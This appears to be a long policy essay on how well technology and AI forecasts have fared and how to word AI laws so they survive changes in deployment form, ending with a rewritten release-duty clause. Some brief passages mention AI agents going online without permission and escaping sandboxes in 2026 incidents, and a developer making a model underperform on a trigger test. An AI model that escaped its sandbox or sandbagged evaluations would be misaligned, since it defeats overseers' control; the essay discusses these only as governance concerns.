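The surveys' success rate depends heavily on whether partly realized topics count. The Tokyo research institute 未来工学研究所 assessed each survey's topics about 20 years later. According to its *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), 28% of the first survey's topics had come true fully and 36% partly, compared with 10% and 58% for the fifth survey. The fifth survey did much worse than the first on full successes alone, but slightly better when partial ones are included. Later surveys also covered more basic science, so the drop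 in full successes doesn't prove that the experts got worse. The institute later graded 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys, for its *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), and again about 70% had come true at least in part.

Because a Delphi survey reports the middle of the range, it can hide a minority who turn out to be right. The experts in the sixth survey expected scientists to clone livestock from body cells in 2015. Scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had answered. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba found that repeating the questions narrowed the spread of predicted dates for around half the topics. A narrower spread makes a forecast look more certain, but doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

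The experts foresaw new services better than they foresaw how people would get them, which is the most useful result for people who write rules about deployment. Every survey since 1971 included services over a network, such as hotel booking. But in 1987 the experts expected electronic newspapers to arrive by scrambled broadcast and digital books on optical cards. In the next survey, they expected ISDN, a digital telephone network, to connect almost every country by 2004. People did get electronic newspapers, digital books and international data connections, but mostly through the internet. In the fourth and fifth surveys, graders blamed a rival technology for around 30% of the topics that hadn't come true, especially in communications.

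### Technology assessment and horizon scanning

A technology assessment is a study of what a technology may do and what a government could do about it. The best-known organisation that did these studies was the US Office of Technology Assessment. Congress created it in 1972 and put it under a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. For each study, the staff consulted a panel of experts and interested groups, often for a year or more, and then set out options for Congress without recommending one. The office published about 750 reports before Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

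The office's foresight is hard to score because its reports seldom made dated predictions, but it did see some problems early. In 1986 it told Congress that computers and networks were making copying cheaper, faster and harder to police, and in 1989 it published a study of home taping. Congress still left computers out of the tape-recorder law it passed in 1992, so the office's advice evidently wasn't enough to produce a durable law.

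In horizon scanning, a quicker method, people search research papers, news and patents for early signs of change and pass on the promising ones for assessment. When Japan's planners chose 702 topics for the eleventh Delphi survey, they drew on 233 such signals and 54 articles, according to the science ministry, MEXT. For the twelfth, they combined scanning and Delphi with scenarios and "visioning", in which people describe the future they want, according to *第12回科学技術予測調査の概要* (2024) from NISTEP, the government institute that runs the surveys.

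A scan lists signals without probabilities, so nobody can say that it was wrong. Its organisers can always point to a signal that turned out to matter. A fair test would also count the signals that led nowhere and the important changes that the scan missed, but nobody seems to have published either count.

### Scenarios, trend lines and tournaments

In scenario planning, people describe several possible futures in detail and ask how a plan would work in each. The method became famous because planners at the oil company Shell had described a sharp rise in oil prices before it happened in 1973. But people remember that scenario because it came true, so it shows little about how often scenarios come true.

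The forecasts of Herman Kahn, an American strategist and pioneer of the method, are easier to grade. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that a panel of eight experts later judged about 45% of these forecasts accurate. Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90 to 95% to come true, although their wording is ambiguous. They were right about business computers and satellite broadcasts, and wrong about human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

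Trend extrapolation means continuing a line from past data. It suits quantities that change steadily, such as the carbon dioxide in the air. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) quotes a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was only 3% too high, but it overstated the increase from the 1972 level of about 327 by about a quarter. Muehlhauser complains that most old forecasts come without a simple baseline, so it is hard to tell whether an accurate forecast reflects skill or an easy question.

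Forecasting tournaments were designed to deal with this problem. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock asked experts precise questions and scored their answers. Their accuracy declined towards chance over about five years, though Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than people often suggest. Tetlock's later tournaments identified "superforecasters", people with unusually good records, but most of those questions covered only one to six months. By comparison, the EU's AI Act took 64 months to go from a draft to enforceable duties for general-purpose models.

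AI has made this kind of forecasting much cheaper. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. De Neufville, who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, had doubted a year earlier that language models could compete, but in August found AI agents in five of the top ten places in a leading tournament (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). A regulator could now afford to ask hundreds of questions a month.

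AI's skill at conditional forecasts is less clear, and Alexander lists them among the remaining challenges. These are the forecasts lawmakers need most. For example, they might want to know whether developers would keep more models for internal use if a law added requirements for releasing them.

*An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasting methods directly. Of nine attributes, only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods such as trend lines were best at predicting when something would happen, while expert panels named the most events that eventually happened. Japan's experience fits this. Muehlhauser isn't convinced by the study's comparison with random guessing. People also tend to draw trend lines where they have good data, so some of the trend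 lines' advantage in timing may come from easier questions.

### How forecasts of AI have done

Most people have recently underestimated AI progress. In October, Todd (2026) assessed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. They reached 94% by September 2026.

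The worst forecasting error was also in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which its AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

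Todd gives two reasons why the 2025 forecast was too slow. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can be as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Extrapolation therefore still requires judgement about which trend to continue and what shape of curve to fit.

Forecasts for a single year were more accurate. The research group Epoch AI ran a survey about AI at the end of 2025, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7% (Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*). The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking, where the median was about 20 percentage points too low. This error matters for governments because hacking is one of the abilities that frontier laws are meant to address.

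*AI 2027* is one of the few forecasts that predicted more change than occurred. The nonprofit AI Futures Project published this detailed story about the next few years of AI in April 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the quantities forecast in the story were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, the group had raised this estimate to between 70 and 90% (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, 2026). The group had also wrongly expected China's government to consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and had overestimated how prominent AI would be in the public's mind.

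The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the results depend on how they are averaged. In February, averaging by category gave a pace of 58 to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. The group published the predictions and data, so others can repeat the calculation.

A sophisticated forecast can also go wrong because of one number. The researcher Ajeya Cotra built an influential model of when AI would become transformative. A retrospective, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, finds that Cotra predicted spending and computing prices well but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year. The real rate was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms would improve 3.7-fold at the assumed rate and 243-fold at the real one. Cotra had said she was least sure of this number.

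### Who foresaw the new deployment forms

Nearly all of these scored forecasts are about what AI can do or about money. A lawmaker who knows that a model will score 94% on a mathematics test still doesn't know whether its developer will publish it, host it or keep it in-house. Hardly anyone has made dated, numerical forecasts about deployment, so there is no equivalent of Todd's scoring for it, and the evidence is mostly essays and proposals.

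Agents are the best example of a change in deployment that people foresaw. In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that companies would turn AI tools into agents because agents would be more useful, but gave no dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, gave dates in "What 2026 Looks Like", published in August 2021, the same month the Future of Life Institute warned the EU about general-purpose AI. He expected that by 2025 developers would be less interested in making models bigger than in running them for longer in "bureaucracies", now called agent scaffolds. In these, several models call on one another and check each other's work. He also expected AI assistants to catch on in 2026.

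Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through Kokotajlo's essay with him. Kokotajlo said he had been lucky with the exact years. He had expected chip factories to open faster and AI propaganda to be much more prominent. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds that the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, two years earlier than the essay predicted.

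Kokotajlo correctly predicted agents but was wrong about how developers would make them. He expected developers to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used programming, mathematics and web research. He made his forecast by asking what people would obviously want to do next with a model that writes well, and the answer turned out to depend little on the training method. This gives some hope that people can forecast deployment even when they can't forecast the science. But a lawmaker in 2021 couldn't have known that his essay would prove more accurate than the many others about AI's future.

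Restricted release was easier to foresee, since OpenAI had held back the full GPT-2 in 2019. In January 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane recommended, but did not predict, "structured access", under which developers would let people use a model in controlled ways without handing over the weights. *AI 2027* did predict that a company would withhold a model. In its scenario, a fictional company decides in January 2027 not to release Agent-2 because it is dangerous. By June 2026, Anthropic was in fact limiting Mythos 5 to selected partners. The scenario got the motive right, but the fictional company mainly used Agent-2 for its own research and didn't offer it to outside organisations to help them defend themselves.

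People also warned about internal use well before the incidents of 2026. In July 2022 Cotra published an essay about an imaginary company that uses many copies of its model for research and loses control of them. METR's warning followed in January 2025. Nobody seems to have predicted how the Hugging Face break-in would happen, but lawmakers could have required developers to isolate and monitor unreleased models without knowing that.

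In all three cases, the new form existed on a small scale, or someone had described it, years before it became important. Predicting how important it would become was much harder than identifying it. Goemans and colleagues reach a similar view about non-model gains. They consider gains from running a model for longer the easiest to forecast, because researchers have measured how performance rises with computing. They consider gains from scaffolds harder to forecast, and the effects of widespread use difficult even to measure today. They also think it is still hard to base important safety decisions on forecasts.

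Some forecasters have started to make checkable predictions about deployment. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) predicts that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents. Another of its predictions is about an AI-led cyberattack that steals all the weights of a closed model. Such a theft would turn a hosted model into one its developer no longer controls. The report publishes predictions annually and grades them the following year.

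### Two old cases tested in hindsight

Servers made the GPL outdated, and computers did the same to the tape-recorder law. These two cases offer a rough test of the methods. The table gives the earliest date by which each method could reasonably have drawn attention to each change. These dates are a best case, because anyone filling in the table now knows what to look for.

| Method | Programs on servers (GPL, 1989) | Music on computers (law of 1992) |
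|---|---|---|
| Delphi survey | 1987: trading over networks, expected by 1994 | November 1992: films and books over a network, expected by 2005 |
| Technology assessment | No obvious study | 1986: study of electronic copying |
| Scenario planning | 1989: companies already rented time on shared computers | 1992: lawmakers knew that computers could record music |
| Horizon scanning | 1996: email on the web | 1993: an online archive of songs |
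| Trend extrapolation | No clear date | For about 1996 |
| Forecasting tournament | Once someone asked, probably by 1999 | Once someone asked |

The trend calculation for music uses round figures. An hour-long album takes up about 635 megabytes on a compact disc, or 53 after twelvefold compression, so ten compressed albums need 530 megabytes. An ordinary hard drive held about 100 megabytes in 1992. If capacity doubled every 18 months, it would pass 530 megabytes around 1996, about two years before Diamond released its portable player, the Rio, in 1998. The calculation works only if the forecaster already knows that people will accept compressed music, which the trend in hard drive capacity doesn't show.

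A forecasting tournament might have been misleading. Suppose that every six months, starting in 1992, forecasters had predicted whether most people would be copying music by computer within the next six months. They would have said no for years and received excellent scores while the law became less and less useful.

Most of the other methods would have given some warning before the rule was finished or within a few years afterward, but they would also have given false alarms. The Japanese experts who foresaw electronic libraries also expected the ISDN network, and a legislature that acted on every topic in their surveys would have written rules for optical cards. The predicted dates were also unreliable. Songs reached portable players seven years before the experts expected films and books to be widely available over a network.

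### A worked forecast

In an invented example, a state agency in 2027 is considering whether to extend a payment safety rule to phone assistants that can use their owners' banking apps. It could ask forecasters whether, on 31 December 2028, at least 5 million phones in the state will have an assistant that can make payments in other companies' apps without asking the owner to approve each one. This is a better question than whether such assistants will "become common", because people could disagree about what counts as common. The agency says in advance that it will use manufacturers' sales reports to determine the answer, and that three named judges will determine it if the reports are unclear.

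Ana puts the probability at 70% and Ben at 40%. The agency scores them with the Brier rule, which squares the difference between the forecast and the result, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0. Lower scores are better. If the answer is yes, Ana gets (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and Ben gets 0.36. If it is no, Ana gets 0.49 and Ben gets 0.16. A forecast of 50% gets 0.25 either way.

Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If Ana believes 70% and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90% instead, her expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

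A forecaster can also choose a probability first and then look for an event that fits it. For each of five categories, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) named one task that it gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one that it gave about a 20% chance. The agency could ask for the number of phones that has an 80% chance of being reached, which would help it decide how many staff it needs.

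The agency compares Ana's and Ben's scores on 40 earlier questions, because one question can't show who is the better forecaster. Ana's scores are better, so the agency gives her forecast twice the weight of Ben's. The combined probability is (2 × 70% + 40%) / 3 = 60%.

The agency estimates that if the assistants catch on, fraud will cost their owners $40 million a year in 2029 and 2030, and that the rule would prevent half of it, or $40 million over the two years. With a 60% chance that the assistants catch on, covering them would prevent an expected $24 million in fraud. Covering them costs $15 million, so it is worth doing, as it would be at any probability above 15/40, or 37.5%.

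Both Ana's and Ben's forecasts are above that, so their disagreement seems not to affect the choice between the first two options. The agency could also wait to see whether the assistants catch on and, if they do, extend the rule in time for 2030. Waiting would save the $15 million if they didn't catch on, but would fail to prevent $20 million of fraud in 2029 if they did.

| Choice | Assistants don't catch on | Assistants catch on | Expected cost at 60% | Expected cost at 40% |
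|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover them now | $15 million | $15 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| Wait, then cover them if needed | $0 | $35 million | $21 million | $14 million |
| Never cover them | $0 | $40 million | $24 million | $16 million |

At 60% the agency should act now, but at Ben's 40% it should wait. The two choices are equally good at about 43%, so in this case a better forecast could change the decision. The result also depends on how damaging the delay is, which is the other half of Collingridge's dilemma. If the agency could extend the rule in a month instead of a year, waiting would be better even at 60%.

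This method works much worse for catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1 in 1,000 chance and another gives it 1 in 10,000. If it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.00000001, so they would still look almost equally good after hundreds of such questions. But if the disaster would cost $100 billion, their expected losses are $100 million and $10 million, and a $50 million rule that would prevent it is worth having only under the first forecast. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show which forecaster to believe, so the agency would have to examine their reasons.

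## How to write a rule that survives a change of deployment form

Lawmakers can make an AI rule depend less on one deployment form by changing how they word it, whom it binds, or who can update it. Most of these techniques have drawbacks. Companies usually find it harder to tell whether they have to comply with a rule that covers more ways of using AI.

### Wording that names no technology

A technology-neutral rule describes a harm or an act without specifying the technology involved. A ban on fraud, for example, applies whether the fraudster uses a hosted model, a downloaded one or a telephone. *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), from the free-market think tank AEI, concludes that neither the states nor Congress should regulate AI as such. The International Center for Law & Economics warns of "targeting errors", in which a rule written before anyone knows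 how people will use a technology may forbid useful things and still miss the harmful ones.

Legal scholars have doubted this principle for some time. In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), the law professor Paul Ohm argued that specific laws have an advantage because they stop applying when the technology changes, so legislators have to debate the matter again. A neutral law lets the police use an old power on a new technology without that debate. In *Tech Neutrality Lets Big Tech Off the Hook*, Hodges (2025) objects that relying on general law for AI is like abolishing speed limits because violence and negligence are already illegal.

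Neutral wording also moves decisions away from legislators. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general, so European standards bodies write the details, and companies do much of the work in those bodies. Neutral wording doesn't always last longer, either. The EU's 2021 draft of the Act was more neutral than the final version, but it was outdated within two years.

### Regulating the company

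Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide whether a rule applies by looking at the company. In their sample clause, a developer is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. They compare AI developers to banks. A bank's mistake can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. A company hosting a model can likewise make it risky overnight by changing its safeguards.

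Under this trigger, the developer reports at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or using, and reports major decisions in between, so nobody has to decide what counts as a new model. This suits internal use, where a system may change every week without ever having a release date. It also covers dangers that aren't properties of a model, such as an employee stealing the developer's methods.

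A developer could split its spending between subsidiaries to stay under the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, evasion would be obvious. Developers could evade compute thresholds too. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that if developers are allowed to leave out repeated computations and abandoned branches of training, they can hide a substantial part of their work from regulators.

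The greater weakness is that a spending threshold misses dangerous models from smaller companies, including strong open-weight models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this problem. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that the special problems come from the models, and that the models' creators vary a great deal. They therefore prefer a compute threshold combined with capability tests.

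### Thresholds that an agency can change

A fixed threshold covers more models over time. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

An American agency can usually change a definition faster than Congress can, but not quickly. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), explains that the agency normally has to publish its proposal, take comments and answer them, which takes from several months to several years. White House review of an important rule typically adds several more months. An agency can skip some steps for good cause. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security did this to put a rule on exports of AI chips to China into effect without the usual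 30-day wait.

The courts have also made updating riskier. Until 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. In 2010, for instance, the Energy Department decided that motors of up to 3 horsepower were "small electric motors". Manufacturers argued that motors above 1 horsepower were not small, but a court upheld the definition. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright*. In *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026*, Garcia (2026) considers agencies' authority significantly weaker as a result.

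Congress can avoid most of the problem by expressly telling an agency to define a term. But an agency allowed to change a number may not be allowed to change what the number measures. Suppose Congress let an agency revise the 10^26 threshold for training compute, and a new kind of AI then became dangerous with very little of it. The agency might be unable to cover that AI. The limits on computer exports had a similar flaw for years.

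One worry is that an agency with broader power will extend a law about catastrophes to everyday chatbots. Arnold and Bernardo suggest a purpose clause to prevent this. The clause could let the agency cover a model only if the model is among the most advanced in some field or substantially increases a named risk. They would also set review dates in advance so that companies can plan.

### Expiry dates and reviews

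A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. The Lawfare essay on sticky statutes recommends limiting how long AI laws last, because early mistakes otherwise last longer than the technology. But a legislature may fail to renew a law it still needs. The Export Administration Act, the statute behind the old computer controls, lapsed in August 2001, and Congress didn't replace it until 2018. Presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force, so the expiry date didn't end the rules or prompt a debate.

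A review clause is safer but easier to ignore. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, examined eight recent EU laws on digital technology. In six, phrases such as "where appropriate" softened the review clause, and in all eight only the European Commission could start a revision. Schrepel wants national authorities, technical bodies and civil society to be able to start one when a measurable threshold is passed. That would be quicker, but companies would find it harder to predict when the rules might change.

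### Liability and duties further down the chain

Liability makes someone pay for harm after it happens. It works for any deployment form if a victim can find out who was responsible. It is weaker for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the developer's expected payment is at most $5 million, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to spend more than that on prevention.

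Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, objects to special liability for AI on other grounds, arguing that heavier penalties would deter people from using AI and favour rich companies over start-ups and nonprofits. Ordinary liability avoids these problems, but is hard to apply when five parties share responsibility for an agent, as in the bakery's case.

Lawmakers can put duties on whoever builds or runs a system. Goemans and colleagues would ask a company to run frontier safety tests if its agent can do much more than the underlying model, but they wouldn't ask this of a company that makes a language-learning app.

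Cloud companies could watch for misuse, including misuse of downloaded weights run on rented computers, which duties on the developer cannot cover. Goemans and colleagues think a sudden rise in a customer's computing use, together with signs of dangerous content, might justify checking the logs if privacy can be protected, unless the customer is verified and has a legitimate purpose.

### Protection that doesn't depend on the model

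Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus may order pieces of DNA from a manufacturer. The company can compare the order with known pathogen sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the customer got advice from a hosted model, a private copy or a textbook. Goemans and colleagues note that the US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers with robust screening.

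That leaves out buyers without federal money, who can look for a supplier that doesn't check. Screening also needs updating. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of toxic proteins could get past some screening software, which its makers then improved. Even so, an AI law with the wrong trigger does less damage if screening is in place. Faster repair of software flaws and bank limits on unusual payments also reduce that damage.

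### Waiting until the target stops moving

In *A Moving Target* (July 2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that nobody yet knew enough to write a comprehensive AI law. Such a law must specify whether it regulates models, systems or laboratories, and the right choice depends on how the technology develops. The EU first targeted finished systems and then large training runs, and each time developers moved on to other approaches.

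Leicht doesn't think lawmakers can solve this by watching for signs that deployment is changing. Chip purchases reveal little, because the same chips can train a model or run one. Effects on jobs and growth are clearer but may come too late. A law could take effect only once models pass some test, but a vague test would leave companies unsure whether the law applies, and a developer could avoid triggering a precise one by making its model underperform. Politicians also get little credit for a law that has no effect yet.

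This is an argument against broad laws only. Leicht opposed a moratorium on state AI laws and supported reporting requirements, whistleblower protection and outside testing, which make sense for nearly any kind of AI. Others are more sceptical of new laws. The Cato Institute (2026) compares predicting AI's direction now with predicting the internet's in 1996, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) holds that "however fast technology may move, the law must not chase it".

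But waiting leaves the old rules and their assumptions in place. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that policymakers designed many of their current tools for AI that performs a single task. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, say that a government builds up "regulatory debt" when it relies on laws written for other purposes. As with hasty patches to a program, each new fix is harder to make than the last. The order that took Fable 5 offline is an example, since officials used export law to deal with a jailbreak. Even the Cato Institute, which would rely mostly on general law, accepts that existing rules may be "ill-fitted" to AI.

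California's experience partly supports both sides. SB 53 consists mostly of the transparency duties that Leicht recommended. It covered the Hugging Face break-in poorly because its definition of an incident usually requires actual harm. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lawmakers had added that requirement to some categories of incident by amendment, and had also removed risk assessments for internal use from the public reports. Better forecasting wouldn't have helped, because an earlier version of the bill was broader. So the case for waiting is fairly strong for licences or detailed rules on agents, but weak for incident reports.

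### Who gains from each choice

A developer usually saves money if lawmakers regulate uses, because the hospitals and employers that use its model then do the compliance work. A firm that builds on someone else's model would rather have the duties fall on the developer. In the EU's negotiations over the AI Act in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that the Act should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such", which would have spared Europe's own developers, such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, wanted the developers of large models to bear more of the responsibility.

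American developers don't fit this pattern neatly. Anthropic supported SB 53, while two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, opposed it. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules on the most capable systems. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines that blueprint provision by provision. A large developer may sincerely want such rules and also benefit from them, since it already writes safety reports and a new competitor would have to start writing them.

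People can also prefer federal law without wanting weak rules. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue that Congress, rather than the states, should act decisively because AI is central to national security.

Supporters of regulation have interests too. Caleb Knapp of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, acknowledged in Fortune that the group has "a direct stake in seeing Congress act". Brookings recommends mandatory outside audits, which would bring business to auditors and testing organisations. Advocates who have spent years on model-level rules would also lose influence if lawmakers decided models were the wrong target.

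Calling a rule's target outdated can therefore be fair criticism, lobbying or both. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have rigid thresholds that probably won't hold up, and calls for Congress to gather evidence through information sharing. Maldonado criticises the same thresholds but proposes replacing them with a regularly updated definition based on dangerous abilities. It helps to ask critics what they would replace the rule with and whom the replacement would bind. Critics who would replace it with nothing, or with a rule that binds only somebody else, may still be right about the threshold, but their proposal would leave the developer with fewer duties.

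### Rewriting a release duty

SB 53's release report requirement is a useful rule to practise on. Simplified, it says a developer must publish an assessment of a new frontier model's catastrophic risks before making the model available to a third party. Under the full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), giving a model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as making it available. The developer of Heron, the imaginary model, could therefore let a contractor test it for months without publishing an assessment.

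Replacing "makes available to a third party" with "uses" would make the rule too broad, because the duty would apply to every half-trained version that a researcher tries for ten minutes. Another part of SB 53 refers to using a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper note that neither California nor New York defines that word, so one developer might take it to mean use by 50 employees and another use by 5,000.

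The duty has to start when the model's computer is connected to the internet, whether or not the developer intended the connection. A rule that applied only when a developer gave a model internet access would have missed the incidents of 2026, because OpenAI hadn't given its agents permission to go online and Anthropic believed its test models had no connection.

A fourth attempt might read:

> 1. This section applies to a company that has trained or is training a frontier model, and to a company whose service lets more than 10,000 customers run agents on one.
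> 2. The company must assess catastrophic risks before it (a) makes a frontier model it trained, or a substantially modified version, available to a third party; (b) first runs a frontier model, finished or in training, with tools on a computer connected to any outside network; or (c) gives agents on its service a new power to act without a person's approval.
> 3. The company must publish its assessment in case (a). Every three months, it must send the state a summary of all its assessments.

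Counting customers avoids the question of whether an agent that starts fifty others is one agent or fifty-one. The quarterly summary, which draws on Ball and Ramakrishnan, means a company doesn't have to notify the state of every change.

| Deployment form | Original duty | Rewritten clause |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Applies at release, not to later copies | The same, but also covers large agent services that run copies |
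| Hosted service | Applies at release | Applies at release, with quarterly summaries |
| Agent on a platform | Covers the model's release only | Also covers new powers on large platforms |
| Embedded product | Covers the model's release only | The same, unless the device uses a large agent service |
| Internal use | Doesn't apply | Applies from the first connected run with tools |

Third Way names three agent platforms that make a good test of the clause. The clause would cover OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, since their operators also train frontier models. OpenClaw is free software that people can run on their own machines, so the clause would miss it unless a large company offered it as a service. The clause would also miss a private copy of Heron and a phone running Heron Mini, which is too small to be a frontier model.

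The wider wording is vaguer in several places. A calculator is a tool, so perhaps almost every test counts as a run "with tools". A mail service that lets Heron delete spam on its own might be an agent service. And if a platform raises an agent's spending limit from €500 to €50,000, the agent has arguably gained no new power, although it has become much more dangerous. Guidance could settle these cases, but companies would have to wait for it or pay lawyers to predict what it will say.

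The clause also creates more work for regulators and companies. Suppose ten developers each release six models a year, and an official needs 40 hours to read each report or summary. Under the original duty, the 60 reports take 2,400 hours to read, or 1.5 full-time jobs at 1,600 hours a year. If the new clause also covers 40 platforms, the 50 companies send 200 summaries a year on top of the 60 reports, which raises the total to 10,400 hours, or 6.5 jobs. Another summary is a small expense for a developer like OpenAI, but a small platform might have to hire someone to write it.

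Even this clause might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI would have had to assess its models before the training runs in May, but it might have written a reassuring assessment because it thought its sandboxes worked. The state would still need a separate duty to report escapes, as LawAI recommends.

### Signs of over-correction

A rule that misses a new deployment form is a problem, but so is one that covers far more than it needs to. Lawmakers have probably gone too far if several of these things happen:

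- Ordinary software falls under the rule. Frazier imagines a start-up that can't release a model for detecting pancreatic cancer because a technology-neutral law treats every "automated decision system" alike. The example is invented, but a real Texas bill, HB 1709, came close. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it could have made a small business write an impact assessment for posting a job advertisement on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees it.
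- The regulator can't read the reports it receives, or companies send the same text every quarter.
- Small firms leave the market while the largest developers hardly change what they do.
- The text covers computing in general. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) makes this charge against a bill from September 2026. An opponent's description isn't enough to establish it, so a reader should check the bill's definitions against an ordinary data centre.
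- The rule restricts a product that nobody sells yet and has no way to lift the restriction if the forecast turns out wrong.
- Lawmakers repeal the old duty before the new one works. If California replaced its release reports with rules for agents, a developer could publish a dangerous model's weights without first telling anyone what it had found.
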